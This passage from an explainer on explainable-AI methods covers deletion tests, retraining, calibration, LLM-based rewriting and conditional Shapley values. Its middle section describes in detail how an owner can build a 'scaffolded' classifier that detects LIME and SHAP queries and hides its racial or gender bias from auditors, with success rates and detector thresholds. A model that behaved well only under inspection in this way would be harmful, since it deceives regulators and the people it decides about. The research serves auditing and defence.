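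The result is more informative about sufficiency than about LIME. For ordinary SNLI models, the lists from random search had an average sufficiency of −1.54, which means the models were, on average, more confident when given the fragments than when given the complete text. If random draws can find such fragments, good sufficiency is weak evidence that a list contains the words the model used. Only Parallel Local Search, which Hase and colleagues designed, consistently beat random search. It starts from ten random lists, swaps tokens and keeps a change only if the score improves, so, like random search, it optimises the score directly.

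In the image experiments, a deletion test on ResNet-50 could not distinguish good explanations from bad ones. Jain and colleagues removed the patches that LIME ranked highest for the network and counted how often its prediction changed. They repeated this with explanations made for a second copy of the network, with those made for a vision transformer, and with random ones. Predictions changed at about the same rate with all four. When they ran the test on the vision transformer and left the patches out of its input, the transformer's own explanations clearly did best.

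Basu and Chakraborty recommend comparing every explanation with random lists of the same length, under more than one replacement function. They tested seven language models on four English tasks, using two attribution methods. When they deleted the words outside the explanation, the explanations did worse than random lists in 18 of the 56 combinations of model, task and method. Changing the replacement function could also reverse the result. For one Llama model on a version of SNLI, explanations based on attention (the weights a network uses to combine tokens) beat 86.4% of random lists under deletion, but only 42.6% when words from other examples filled the gaps. For a Qwen model on the same task, the figures were 77.3% and 77.5%. That agreement is much better evidence that the explanations identified words the model relied on.

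These precautions are not yet routine. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) evaluates attributions for vision-language models by blurring parts of the image and replacing words in the question with filler (padding) tokens.

### Retraining the model after every deletion

Sara Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) had earlier raised a different objection to deletion tests in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. (Sara Hooker is not the Hooker who studied permutation importance.) They argued that when accuracy falls after a deletion, one can't tell whether the model has lost useful information or is just reacting to strange inputs.

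Their alternative, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), ranks the pixels of every training and test image by importance, replaces the top share with the average colour and trains a new network from scratch on the altered images. A larger drop in the new network's accuracy means a better ranking. ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of normal test images correctly. When 90% of the pixels were replaced at random, the original network's accuracy fell to 0.5%, but a network trained on such images reached 63.53%. Retraining matters because most of the original network's drop came from unfamiliar inputs. The remaining tenth of the pixels still contained enough information to classify most images.

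Hase and colleagues accept that retraining changes the result but reject the reasoning. They reply that there is no ambiguity about why a particular trained model's confidence fell, because somebody replaced the features and the model responds to that replacement by becoming less confident. Asking what would have happened if the altered input had been familiar means asking about a different model, and Hooker and colleagues concede that the network they evaluate is not the one that produced the explanations. Hase and colleagues therefore base their own case on what readers expect.

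The reply is right about causes, but it also applies to their own remedy, Counterfactual Training, which produces a different model too. In practice, though, a developer can deploy the retrained model and then explain individual predictions of the model people actually use. ROAR trains networks only for the test, and it can evaluate a large set of explanations but not an individual one.

ROAR scores can also improve for reasons unrelated to the model. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred the importance maps before running the test. Blurring can't add information about the network, yet it improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons. Neighbouring pixels carry similar information, so most of the picture is still recoverable after scattered pixels are removed, whereas following a blurred map removes whole regions. On a set of bird photographs,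 networks retrained after random removal of half the pixels were 71% accurate, compared with 28% when the removed half was a single randomly placed rectangle.

### Correcting the probabilities

Another repair takes less compute because it adjusts the network's probabilities without changing the network itself. Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, start from the fact that classifiers are often badly calibrated on altered inputs. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct.

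They measure the importance of a set of features S across a whole data set by how much those features improve the model's predictions:

v(S) = E{ L(f_∅(X), Y) } − E{ L(f_S(X), Y) }

Y is the correct label, f_S is the model's output when only the features in S keep their values, and f_∅ is its output when none do. L is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. Their theorem splits this quantity into three parts:

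v(S) = D(P_Y ‖ f_∅(X)) + I(f_S(X), Y) − CE(f_S)

The first term, which is the same for every S, measures how far the model's output on a completely blanked input is from the actual label frequencies. I is the mutual information, or how much the model's output reveals about the correct label. CE is the calibration error on inputs that keep only S.

The formula is easy to derive if the replacement values are fixed, so that f_∅ is constant. Let H(Y) be the uncertainty about the label before seeing any features. The expected loss with S is H(Y) − I(f_S(X), Y) + CE(f_S), and the expected loss with every feature blanked is H(Y) + D(P_Y ‖ f_∅(X)). Subtracting one from the other cancels H(Y) and gives the theorem.

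Suppose two words are equally informative, with I = 0.30 for each, and the first term is zero. If the calibration error is 0.02 when only the first word remains and 0.20 when only the second does, their scores are 0.28 and 0.10, whereas both would be 0.30 with perfect calibration. The second word looks much less important only because the model is overconfident or underconfident without the first.

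Decker and colleagues also give a bound for explanations of single predictions. With probability at least 1 − δ, the mean squared difference between the actual attributions and those of a perfectly calibrated model is at most 2·CE_max + √(8 log(1/δ)), where CE_max is the largest calibration error over all sets S. This bound is too loose to be useful at 95% confidence, where the second term alone is 4.9. Shapley values for a probability lie between −1 and 1, so their mean squared difference can't exceed 4 anyway. The case for calibrating local explanations therefore depends on the experiments.

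Their method, ReCalX, sorts altered inputs into bins according to the share of features replaced, for example ten bins from 0–10% to 90–100%. For each bin, it takes 200 labelled examples and alters each in ten random ways. It then finds the temperature T that minimises the loss on these 2,000 inputs and uses it whenever an explainer's query falls into that bin:

p_k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

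The z values are the network's raw scores for the classes. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even, and one below 1 makes them more extreme. Temperature never changes the order of the classes, so the predicted class stays the same.

ReCalX reduced the calibration error. When image regions were replaced with zeros, ResNet-50's largest error across the bins fell from 0.418 to 0.013. Using one temperature fitted to unaltered images was less reliable, and it raised a vision transformer's largest error from 0.262 to 0.306. For tabular models, ReCalX reduced the error by between 6.9% and 92.3%.

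The explanations improved less. On an electricity-price data set, Decker and colleagues removed the three features with the highest average Shapley values and retrained the model. Its loss rose by 33% when the ranking came from calibrated outputs and by 24% when it came from the original ones. LIME's explanations for the vision transformer also became steadier, with average sensitivity to tiny changes in the image falling from 1.498 to 1.155. An earlier paper, *Why Uncertainty Calibration Matters for Reliable Perturbation-based Explanations* (Decker, Tresp and Buettner, 2025), compared Shapley values with records of where people looked for evidence in the same images. With calibration, the rank correlation for one network rose from 0.164 to 0.240, a clear gain but still weak.

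An auditor could use ReCalX without access to the model's internals, provided the model returns probabilities for all classes and the auditor has a few hundred labelled examples. The logarithms of those probabilities can replace the raw scores, because the two differ only by a constant that cancels out. But adjusting the temperature can't correct a wrong prediction. If a network classifies a partly blacked-out image of a dog as a crossword puzzle, ReCalX can lower its confidence, but the top prediction will still be crossword puzzle.

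### Rewriting the text

*LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) avoids fragments by having a large language model write complete sentences. It keeps LIME's linear model but changes how the altered copies are written. The program selects which words to keep unchanged, and the language model fills the gaps with fluent text. Each selection produces one new sentence. Half of the 20 sentences are meant to preserve the classifier's prediction, and the other half to push it towards a different class. The classifier then scores all 20, and the linear fit gives more weight to sentences that resemble the original in wording and meaning.

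The researchers tested this on 150 texts that a BERT classifier had labelled correctly, 50 from each of three data sets. They compared the attributions with words that human annotators had marked as important, using ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen marked word ranks above a randomly chosen unmarked one. Guessing would score 0.5. Integrated Gradients, included for comparison, needs access to the model's internals.

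| Method | Film reviews | Hate speech | Grammatical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| SHAP | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LIME-LLM with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |
| LIME-LLM with GPT-4.1 | 0.578 | 0.550 | 0.578 |
| LIME-LLM with Gemini 3 Flash | 0.682 | 0.659 | 0.544 |

LIME does especially badly when the task is to detect grammatical errors, because deleting words from a broken sentence breaks it further and reveals little about the original error. LIME-LLM beat LIME on every data set with every rewriting model. But on a second measure that puts more weight on precision, Integrated Gradients was ahead for film reviews and hate speech.

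The explanation now also depends on the rewriting model, much as an image explanation depends on the fill colour. Switching from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to GPT-4.1 lowered the film-review score from 0.681 to 0.578, although the classifier and the reviews were the same. Safety filters can also interfere. LLiMe, an older method in which a language model paraphrases freely, produced no valid explanation for 86% of the hate-speech texts, probably because the language model refused to paraphrase them.

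The evaluation has a more serious problem. LIME-LLM deliberately masks words likely to matter, such as strong sentiment words, and the rewriting model has to predict which replacements would change the label. Some of the importance it finds could therefore come from what the rewriting model has learned about sentiment rather than from the classifier. Comparing the result with human judgement would not expose this, because a capable language model can also identify the words people consider important. Basu and Chakraborty found no detectable correlation between agreement with human annotators and performance on their deletion tests, using three language models and about 400 examples for each. A better test would use a classifier with a known defect, such as one trained to respond to an irrelevant word. If LIME-LLM still highlighted the sentiment words, its fluent sentences would be hiding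 the defect.

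## How a biased classifier was hidden from LIME and SHAP

In 2020, Slack and colleagues showed that a model's owner can also distort explanations on purpose. They built classifiers that used only race or gender to make predictions, yet in most cases LIME and SHAP ranked some other feature first.

In the attack scenario, the owner of a biased classifier wants to use it for decisions about parole, bail or credit, and regulators with black-box access will probably refuse it if they discover the bias. The owner has a sample of real records and knows how LIME and SHAP alter them, since both methods are public. Researchers call the owner's aim fairwashing, which means making an unfair model look fair through misleading explanations or audit evidence.

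Baniecki and Biecek include this among the ten most common attacks on explanations. They define it as the owner replacing a model with another that gives nearly the same outputs on real data but a different explanation for at least one prediction.

### Two rules that agree on every real record

An example with two yes/no features shows why such a swap is possible. Suppose the only real records are (1,1) and (0,0). One rule returns feature 1, and another returns feature 2.

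| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | "Use feature 1" | "Use feature 2" | Real record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | no |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | no |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |

No test on real records can distinguish the rules. Suppose we explain the output for (1,1) using (0,0) as the single reference record. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) calls this version of the method Baseline Shapley. Under "use feature 1", adding feature 1 raises the output from 0 to 1 whether it comes first or second, and adding feature 2 never changes the output, so the attributions are (1,0). Under "use feature 2", they are (0,1). Both pairs add up to 1, as the sum rule requires.

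Now suppose feature 1 is a sensitive feature, such as race or gender, that should not affect a decision. An owner could write a program that applies "use feature 1" to real records and "use feature 2" to everything else. Its outputs exactly match the "use feature 2" column, so SHAP gives the sensitive feature an attribution of 0.

By the standard of Janzing and colleagues, this explanation is again accurate. Conditional sampling would give both rules the same attributions.

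The example is too small to show any harm, though, because the two features are equal for everyone and nobody's decision depends on which one the owner uses. The deception matters only if the harmless feature differs from the sensitive one among real people. But then all four combinations occur in the data, so the program needs another way to recognise an explainer's queries.

### The scaffolded classifier

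Slack and colleagues used the other columns of the record for this. Their construction, which they call scaffolding, combines two rules:

e(x) = f(x) if x comes from the distribution of real data

e(x) = ψ(x) otherwise

Here f is the biased rule that the owner wants to use, ψ is a harmless rule that ignores the sensitive feature, and e is the scaffolded classifier that the regulator receives. The scaffolded classifier applies f to real defendants or applicants and ψ to most of the altered copies that the explainer generates. The explanation depends mostly on those copies.

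The owner doesn't know the true distribution, so a detector has to estimate which records come from it. Slack and colleagues altered the records in their sample the way the explainer would, labelled each record as real or altered, and trained an ordinary random forest to tell them apart. The method works with any kind of model because it doesn't need access to f's internals.

LIME's queries are easy to recognise. For this experiment, Slack and colleagues imitated them by adding random noise to each column separately. This noise breaks correlations between columns and turns whole numbers, such as counts of earlier arrests, into fractions. The researchers then reduced the records to two dimensions with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. Even in two dimensions, the real and altered records occupied visibly different regions.

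To recognize SHAP's queries, the detector has to look for odd combinations of values. *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception* (Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja, 2021) gives the example of a large house at a low price. But a query that keeps nearly all of a record's values may still look real.

Carmichael and Scheirer (2022), in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, later rebuilt the scaffolded classifiers and measured the detectors' balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of real records and the share of queries identified correctly. Guessing would score 0.5. The detectors scored 0.99 on LIME's queries and between 0.71 and 0.85 on SHAP's.

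### Three data sets and three crude rules

Slack and colleagues tested the idea on three data sets. COMPAS is a risk score that courts in some US states use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica collected the COMPAS data in 2016. Communities and Crime combines census, police and crime figures for US communities, and German Credit contains loan applications. The feature counts below come from Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja, who repeated the experiment with the same data.

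| Data set | Records | Features | What the biased rule uses | What the harmless rule uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 6,172 defendants | 7 | Whether the defendant is African American | One or two random columns |
| Communities and Crime | 1,994 communities | 100 | White share of the population | One or two random columns |
| German Credit | 1,000 applicants | 25 | Gender | Loan rate as a percentage of income |

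The biased rules used only a sensitive attribute. For COMPAS, this was race, and the rule returned 1 for every African American defendant and 0 for everyone else. The experiment therefore used the COMPAS data but did not examine the COMPAS score.

The random columns contained zeros and ones unrelated to race. With one random column, the harmless rule returned that column's value. With two, it returned 1 if exactly one of them was 1. German Credit is the more realistic case because the harmless rule used a column that was already in the dataset. A lender could easily defend using the loan rate, whereas a regulator might well ask why a model uses a random column to classify people as dangerous.

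The researchers built the classifiers on 90% of each data set and explained the predictions for the remaining 10%. LIME and SHAP both correctly ranked the sensitive feature first for the plain biased rules. The researchers then ran both tools on the scaffolded classifiers and counted how often the sensitive feature was no longer ranked first.

| Explainer and harmless rule | COMPAS | Communities and Crime | German Credit |
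|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, one feature | 100% | 100% | 91% |
| SHAP, one feature | 84% | 100% | 85% |
| SHAP, two features | 67% | 71% | not tested |

For one COMPAS defendant, LIME gave race a coefficient of −0.42 under the plain biased rule and gave every other feature about zero. With the scaffolding added, LIME gave race 0.0 and the random column 0.42, although the decision rule for real defendants had not changed.

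LIME did no better when the harmless rule used two random columns. It ranked those columns first and second for nearly everyone, and ranked race third about as often as any other feature.

### Why SHAP hid less

In the COMPAS test with one random column, SHAP still ranked race first for 16% of the 618 held-out defendants, or about 99 people. With two random columns, it ranked race first for a third of them. These results contradict the paper's introduction, which states that neither tool flagged the sensitive feature as important for any test case.

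Slack and colleagues attribute this to the sum rule. The record being explained is real, so the biased rule scores it, even though the harmless rule scores nearly all the queries. SHAP has to divide the difference between that score and the baseline among the features, and when no single feature stands out, it tends to spread the credit over several.

For example, in an idealised case there are ten features, the detector recognises every query, and the harmless rule returns 1 for half the background data, so the baseline is 0.5. The biased rule gives a defendant 1, while the harmless rule would give him 0.

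With one harmless column, adding his value for that column lowers the average output from 0.5 to 0, a change of −0.5. The output stays at 0 until the last feature arrives. That feature completes the real record, the biased rule takes over, and the output jumps by 1. Each of the ten features is equally likely to arrive last, so each receives a tenth of the jump:

φ(harmless column) = −0.5 + 0.1 = −0.4

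φ(race) = φ(each other feature) = 0.1

The sum is −0.4 + 9 × 0.1 = 0.5, which equals the score of 1 minus the baseline. The harmless column is far ahead of race when ranked by size.

With two harmless columns, and all four combinations of their values equally common in the background data, knowing only one of them reveals nothing about the harmless rule's output. The two therefore share the change of −0.5 equally:

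φ(each harmless column) = −0.25 + 0.1 = −0.15

φ(race) = φ(each other feature) = 0.1

The attributions still add up to 0.5, but the lead over race has shrunk from 0.3 to 0.05. Real detectors also misclassify some of SHAP's queries as real records. The classifier applies the biased rule to those queries, which increases race's attribution, and a small increase is now enough to rank race first. LIME's coefficients don't have to add up to a particular total, and the original record is only one of thousands of points used in its fit.

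A regulator who explains hundreds of predictions would notice that race is the top feature in 16% of the explanations. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja observe that even a few such cases would be enough to raise the alarm. A defendant who sees only his own explanation can't check whether race ranks first in other people's.

In *Rule of Thumb*, Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment and found SHAP easier to deceive than the original figures suggest. They tested LIME and SHAP on five classifiers each, one for German Credit and two for each of the other data sets. In nine of the ten runs, the sensitive feature ranked first in at most 5% of cases. The exception was SHAP on COMPAS with two random columns, where race ranked first in 35% of cases, close to the one third in the original experiment.

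Rawal and colleagues also recorded which features ranked second. For COMPAS with one random column, SHAP ranked race second in 55% of cases. For Communities and Crime, it did so in about 40%, although a feature chosen at random from the roughly 100 in that data set would rank second only about 1% of the time. LIME ranked race second in only 0.5% of cases on the same data. The scaffolding therefore removed race almost completely from LIME's explanations for Communities and Crime, but often only moved it down one place in SHAP's.

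### The cost to the owner

A scaffolded classifier is useful to its owner only if it still makes the biased decisions. Slack and colleagues measured this as fidelity, here the share of held-out records on which the scaffolded classifier gave the same output as the biased rule alone.

| Version | COMPAS | Communities and Crime | German Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built to deceive LIME | 100% | 100% | 100% |
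| Built to deceive SHAP | 91% | 75% | 80% |

The classifier's 75% agreement with the biased rule means that the detector mistook about half of the real communities for queries, because the random column agrees with the rule about half the time by chance. The classifier therefore used the random column for about half of its actual decisions. SHAP's explanations in that test, which ranked the sensitive feature first for none of the communities, were partly true for this reason.

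The loss is not inevitable, since Carmichael and Scheirer's versions for SHAP agreed with the biased rule on 97% to 99% of the communities. Their figures for the other two data sets were close to the original ones, at 91% to 93% for COMPAS and 83% for German Credit. Their versions for LIME agreed with the rule in 99% to 100% of cases. In both studies, a classifier could deceive LIME and still apply the biased rule to almost all real cases, whereas deceiving SHAP usually meant giving the harmless decision in some of them.

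### How good the detector has to be

Slack and colleagues also trained detectors of varying quality on COMPAS and compared the explanations. They measured quality by the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of records flagged as queries that really are queries) with recall (the share of queries that the detector flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

With poor detectors, both explainers still ranked race first. LIME continued to do so until the detector's F1 score reached about 0.8, then failed abruptly. SHAP's explanations began to change at about 0.45, but gradually, and only a very accurate detector hid race from SHAP completely. Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025), in *SHLIME*, repeated this test, mostly with the original code, and obtained nearly identical curves, with LIME failing above about 0.75 and SHAP's explanations starting to change at about 0.5.

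These thresholds need careful interpretation because an F1 score does not show which kind of mistake a detector makes. If half the records are queries, a detector that calls everything a query has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 score of 0.67. The scaffolded classifier would then apply the harmless rule to everyone, and its explanation would correctly show no bias. The F1 score is therefore informative about the deception only alongside how often the classifier agrees with the biased rule.

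### Changing the explainer's settings

Slack and colleagues tried several unusual settings that a regulator might use to avoid the deception. On COMPAS, most made no difference. For LIME, they varied the distance constant σ from 0.15√M to 0.95√M, where M is the number of features and the default is 0.75√M, and the deception worked equally well throughout. Concentrating on nearby copies apparently doesn't help if even those are easy to recognise. Changing the way LIME measures distance had no effect either.

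For SHAP, the owner had prepared for background data made up of ten cluster centres. Using five or fifteen centres did not help the regulator, and replacing the background data with zeros made the deception more effective.

Switching to a different explainer was more useful. Classifiers built to deceive LIME did not deceive SHAP, and those built to deceive SHAP had mixed success against LIME. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja also tested IME, an older method that estimates Shapley values by averaging differences between the model's outputs on sampled inputs, without fitting a linear model. IME was the most robust of the three, even with its usual sampling and against classifiers built to deceive it. How easily a tool is deceived therefore depends on how it samples and averages, and can differ considerably even between two tools that estimate Shapley values.

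An owner who doesn't know which explainer the regulator will use therefore has a harder task than the one in these tests. Carmichael and Scheirer describe a fictional company, ACME, that knows neither the explainer nor the date of the audit, but in their experiments they trained a separate detector for each explainer.

### What the experiments establish

The biased rules were much simpler than any model a court or bank would use. Slack and colleagues describe them as having a demographic parity ratio of 0, meaning one group never receives an outcome that the other does. An auditor could discover this without an explainer by comparing decisions for African American defendants with those for everyone else. Rawal and colleagues' method, which learns only from real records and the model's existing outputs, ranked the sensitive feature first in at least 89% of cases for the same scaffolded classifiers.

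A real lender's model would more likely combine dozens of features and give gender a modest influence. Slack and colleagues did not test whether scaffolding would hide such a model as well. The later studies reuse the same data sets and the same kind of one-feature rule, so they confirm that the original measurements are broadly repeatable, but not that the results extend to realistic models.

Even so, one working example refutes the claim that a model is unbiased if its explanations show no bias. LIME's explanations for the COMPAS defendants gave race no importance, although the classifier scored every one of them by race. A regulator who approved models based on such explanations would have approved this one. A more realistic biased rule would change how easily other tests could catch it, but the explanations still could not guarantee that the model was unbiased.

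The risk from this attack depends on who controls the model. A developer who runs SHAP on her own classifier has no reason to install a detector, so she need only worry about accidental distortions. A bank that rents a model has to trust its supplier. A regulator deals with the party that has the strongest motive to cheat. Black-box access hides the deception, whereas anyone who could read the program would find two decision rules and a component that chooses between them.

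Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja compare the danger to "Dieselgate", the scandal over Volkswagen cars whose software recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Neither Slack and colleagues nor the researchers who repeated their experiment report any company deploying a classifier that behaves well only under inspection.

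## Shapley values that stay close to real data

Scaffolding works against SHAP because most of SHAP's queries are invented records, and the model's owner decides how the model answers them. SHAP's original definition would have avoided such queries. It uses the conditional value function, under which the model's output for a set S of known features is its average over people who really have those values:

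v(S) = E{ f(X) | X_S = x_S }

The marginal value function, which SHAP uses in practice, fills in the other features' values from random records, even when they don't fit the values being kept. Sarpong and Commey point out that the marginal and conditional value functions agree only when the features are independent of one another. Researchers often call conditional Shapley values on-manifold and marginal ones off-manifold.

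The rules "use feature 1" and "use feature 2" show the difference. Suppose the records (1,1) and (0,0) are equally common, and we want to explain the output for (1,1). With no feature known, both rules return 0.5 on average. Learning that either feature is 1 leaves only the record (1,1), for which both rules return 1. The first feature learned therefore raises the average from 0.5 to 1, and the second adds nothing. Each feature comes first in one of the two orders, so each gets 0.25 under both rules.

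| Value function | "Use feature 1" | "Use feature 2" |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | (0.5, 0) | (0, 0.5) |
| Conditional | (0.25, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.25) |

Any two models that agree on all real data have the same exact conditional Shapley values, because the calculation never uses their outputs on anything else. A model's owner therefore can't change these values without changing the model's output for at least some real people.

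### A census model that stopped reading the sex column

Frye and colleagues tested this on records of 49,000 people from the 1994 US census. They trained a neural network on 13 features to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and it was right 85% of the time. Then they trained it further, adding a penalty for any change in its output when they switched only a person's recorded sex.

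The retrained network made the same prediction as the original for more than 98.5% of the data and was just as accurate. Its marginal Shapley value for sex, averaged over many people, fell to zero, while the conditional value barely changed.

The network could do without the sex column because other columns reveal much of the same information. Anyone whose relationship is "husband", for instance, is almost certainly a man. If the other columns determined sex exactly, the model's owner could replace the sex column with a formula that reconstructs it from them. The new model would make the same decisions, but marginal SHAP would report no dependence on sex.

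The 98.5% would be unsurprising if the original network relied only slightly on the sex column, because removing that reliance would then change few predictions. In a related census experiment, Frye and colleagues found that sex had a relatively small Shapley value to begin with. The result therefore shows that a marginal value of zero is compatible with almost unchanged behaviour, but not that an owner could treat a heavily biased network in this way and keep its decisions.

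### Credit for a feature the model never reads

Conditional values have a drawback, which Janzing and colleagues showed with their program that returns its first input, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. The problem arises even when the two inputs are not identical. Suppose both follow a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1) with a correlation of 0.9, and we explain the output for the record (1,1).

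| Known features | Marginal average | Conditional average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ = 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The marginal attributions are 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. Under the conditional rule, x₂ adds 0.9 when it comes first and nothing when it comes second, so it gets 0.45 even though the model never uses it. The remaining 0.55 goes to x₁.

For the record (0.3, 1), the same calculation gives −0.15 to x₁ and 0.45 to x₂. The value for x₁ is negative because someone who knew only that x₂ was 1 would expect an output of 0.9, and learning x₁ would lower that expectation. These values are plainly wrong as a description of what the program does with its inputs.

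Janzing and colleagues attribute the problem to confusing observing a value with setting it. Observing that x₂ is 1 makes a high x₁ likely, so the expected output rises, whereas setting x₂ to 1 doesn't change x₁. They conclude that a non-zero conditional Shapley value doesn't imply that the model depends on the feature, and they warn against "improving" SHAP with better conditional estimates.

This is consistent with Shapley's rule that a player who never makes a difference gets nothing, though it looks like a violation. The rule applies to the value function v, and x₂ does make a difference to v. Sundararajan and Najmi observe that Shapley's other guarantees also hold for v, but people want them to hold for f.

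They also describe how this could mislead a fairness check. If a lender truthfully says that its model doesn't use a certain feature, conditional values may still give that feature a large attribution and make the lender appear dishonest. In their test, a linear model of diabetes progression ignored seven of its ten features, and all seven got non-zero conditional values.

In Frye and colleagues' view, conditional values measure how much the model depends on the information in each feature, wherever that information enters, though they accept that the values don't track the formula inside the program. They prove that as a model approaches the true probabilities, v(S) approaches p(y | x_S), the probability of the outcome given only the known features. To check this, they trained a random forest to predict from ten yes/no answers about other drugs whether a person had ever taken LSD. They then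 trained 1,024 more forests, one for every subset of the ten answers, and divided the accuracy among the answers by Shapley's rule. The result matched the conditional values of the original forest. It did not match the marginal values, or the Tree SHAP values computed from the trees' branch counts instead of background data.

The agreement is good evidence that conditional values show which features predict the outcome. But it also illustrates the objection. Because the values describe the population as well as the model, a forest that ignored one of two equivalent answers would get much the same explanation.

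Neither conditional nor marginal Shapley values are enough on their own to assess fairness. In a population where men earn more, a conditional value for gender can't distinguish a lender that uses gender directly from one that uses only income, while a marginal value misses indirect use of gender. A large conditional value for a sensitive feature is therefore a reason to investigate, even if the marginal value is zero.

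Knowing which features cause others can sometimes help. In *Asymmetric Shapley values*, Frye and colleagues average only over orders in which known causes come before their effects. If x₁ causes x₂ in the example above, x₁ always comes first and the attributions are (1, 0). If x₂ causes x₁, they are (0.1, 0.9). In the census data, the researchers put age, sex, native country and race before the eight other features because, for example, a job can't change a person's age. Sex then had the largest value and accounted for about 3 percentage points of the network's accuracy. The method depends on getting the causal order right, which is easier than usual with the census data.

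Researchers don't agree on which version is standard. Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, write that conditional values have "become standard". According to *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026), the marginal view has become dominant in recent work, and the most common packages use it. The difference may partly reflect the software people use. *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation* (2026) notes that the popular shap package mainly estimates marginal values, while the shapr package estimates conditional ones. *InstaSHAP* (2025), which uses conditional values itself, notes that marginal values have been easier to use because they require hardly any changes to the model.

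Readers may also prefer explanations that stray further from the data. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts compared several kinds of Shapley value and rated joint-marginal the clearest. It draws each missing feature separately, so it breaks even the correlations among replacement values that ordinary marginal sampling preserves.

### Estimating an average over people who may not exist

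The obvious way to calculate a conditional average is to look up the records that share the known values, but this fails when the values are precise. If nobody else in the files has exactly the applicant's income or exactly her rent, her own record is the only match for either value. Sundararajan and Najmi show that when every value is unique, the first feature added gets all the credit. Since each feature is equally likely to come first, all features get identical attributions regardless of the model. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the data is enough to cause this.

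Frye and colleagues propose two ways around the problem. The first is to train a generative model to complete partial records. They use a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each record into a few numbers and then rebuilds it, and add a second encoder that uses only the known features. The program draws several completions, runs f on each and averages the outputs.

The alternative is a surrogate model g, which predicts the output of f directly from the known features. Its training examples are real records with some features blanked out, and training minimises

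E{ |f(x) − g(x_S)|² }

The best possible guess under squared error is an average, so a perfect g would return v(S), the average of f over everyone who shares the known values.

The same squared error can also be used to judge any estimate of v(S), and lower is better. It can't reach zero, because part of a record doesn't fully determine the model's output. For the drug data, where Frye and colleagues could look up matching records, the lowest achievable error was 0.0436.

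| Data | Marginal sampling | Generative model | Surrogate model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug use | 0.0634 | 0.0536 | 0.0441 |
| Abalone (shellfish measurements) | 0.0647 | 0.0293 | 0.0200 |
| Census | 0.0344 | 0.0300 | 0.0250 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.0448 | 0.0257 | 0.0121 |

The surrogate was more accurate everywhere and needed about a tenth as many model runs. However, it can be used to explain only the model it was trained on, whereas one generative model can be used to explain many models that use the same data.

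Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, found faults in both the generative model and the surrogate. When they trained the generative model on small colour photographs, its completions altered pixels it was supposed to keep, changing, for example, the colour of a bird or a dog's right ear. They also proved that the surrogate with the lowest possible training error reproduces the lookup method, including its identical attributions. A surrogate that generalises well won't go that far, but its training target still pushes it towards the lookup method.

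They illustrate this with f = 10x₁ − 10x₂ and an irrelevant third feature. For the record (3, −3, 10), a surrogate based on nearest neighbours still gave the third feature more importance than the average of the other two, even with 100,000 records. The case is extreme, since x₃ had a standard deviation of 1 and a value of 10 would practically never occur. But people often want a record explained because it is unusual.

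Fitting a separate regression for every group of features can give more accurate estimates, but eight features already require about 250 regressions and fourteen require more than 16,000. Olsen and Christensen reduce the computation with TabPFN, a network pretrained on more than 100 million artificial tables. It uses a new table as context and predicts from it immediately, without retraining for each group.

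On the abalone data with all eight features, TabPFN had an error of about 1.14, compared with 1.18 for the best earlier method and 9.14 for marginal sampling. These errors are on a different scale from those in the table. Running time fell from roughly 12 hours to 4 minutes, although the two methods ran on different hardware.

TabPFN did worse when the model being explained was a random forest, whose output changes in jumps. Olsen and Christensen call the shortfall slight, but their figures for the wine data look worse. TabPFN's errors ranged from 0.129 to 0.145 on that data, while a regression based on random forests had an error of 0.071 and plain marginal sampling had 0.145. Choosing an estimator that resembles the model seems to matter a great deal, but an auditor with black-box access may not know what kind of model it is.

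Computation is also still slow for larger tables. Explaining predictions for 162 people in a census data set with 14 features took three days with one version of TabPFN and 35 days with a tree-based alternative. Users often don't know how far to trust the results either. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* reports that shapr and a newer package, xplainfi, provide no confidence intervals with established guarantees for the conditional importances they return, and proposes a way to construct them.

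### Attacks through thinly populated regions

Conditional values are harder to manipulate than marginal ones, but Yeh and colleagues show that they aren't immune. The weakness is visible when we write the conditional average in terms of the density p, which measures how common each kind of record is:

v(S) = ∫ f(x_S, x_rest) · p(x_S, x_rest) / p(x_S) dx_rest

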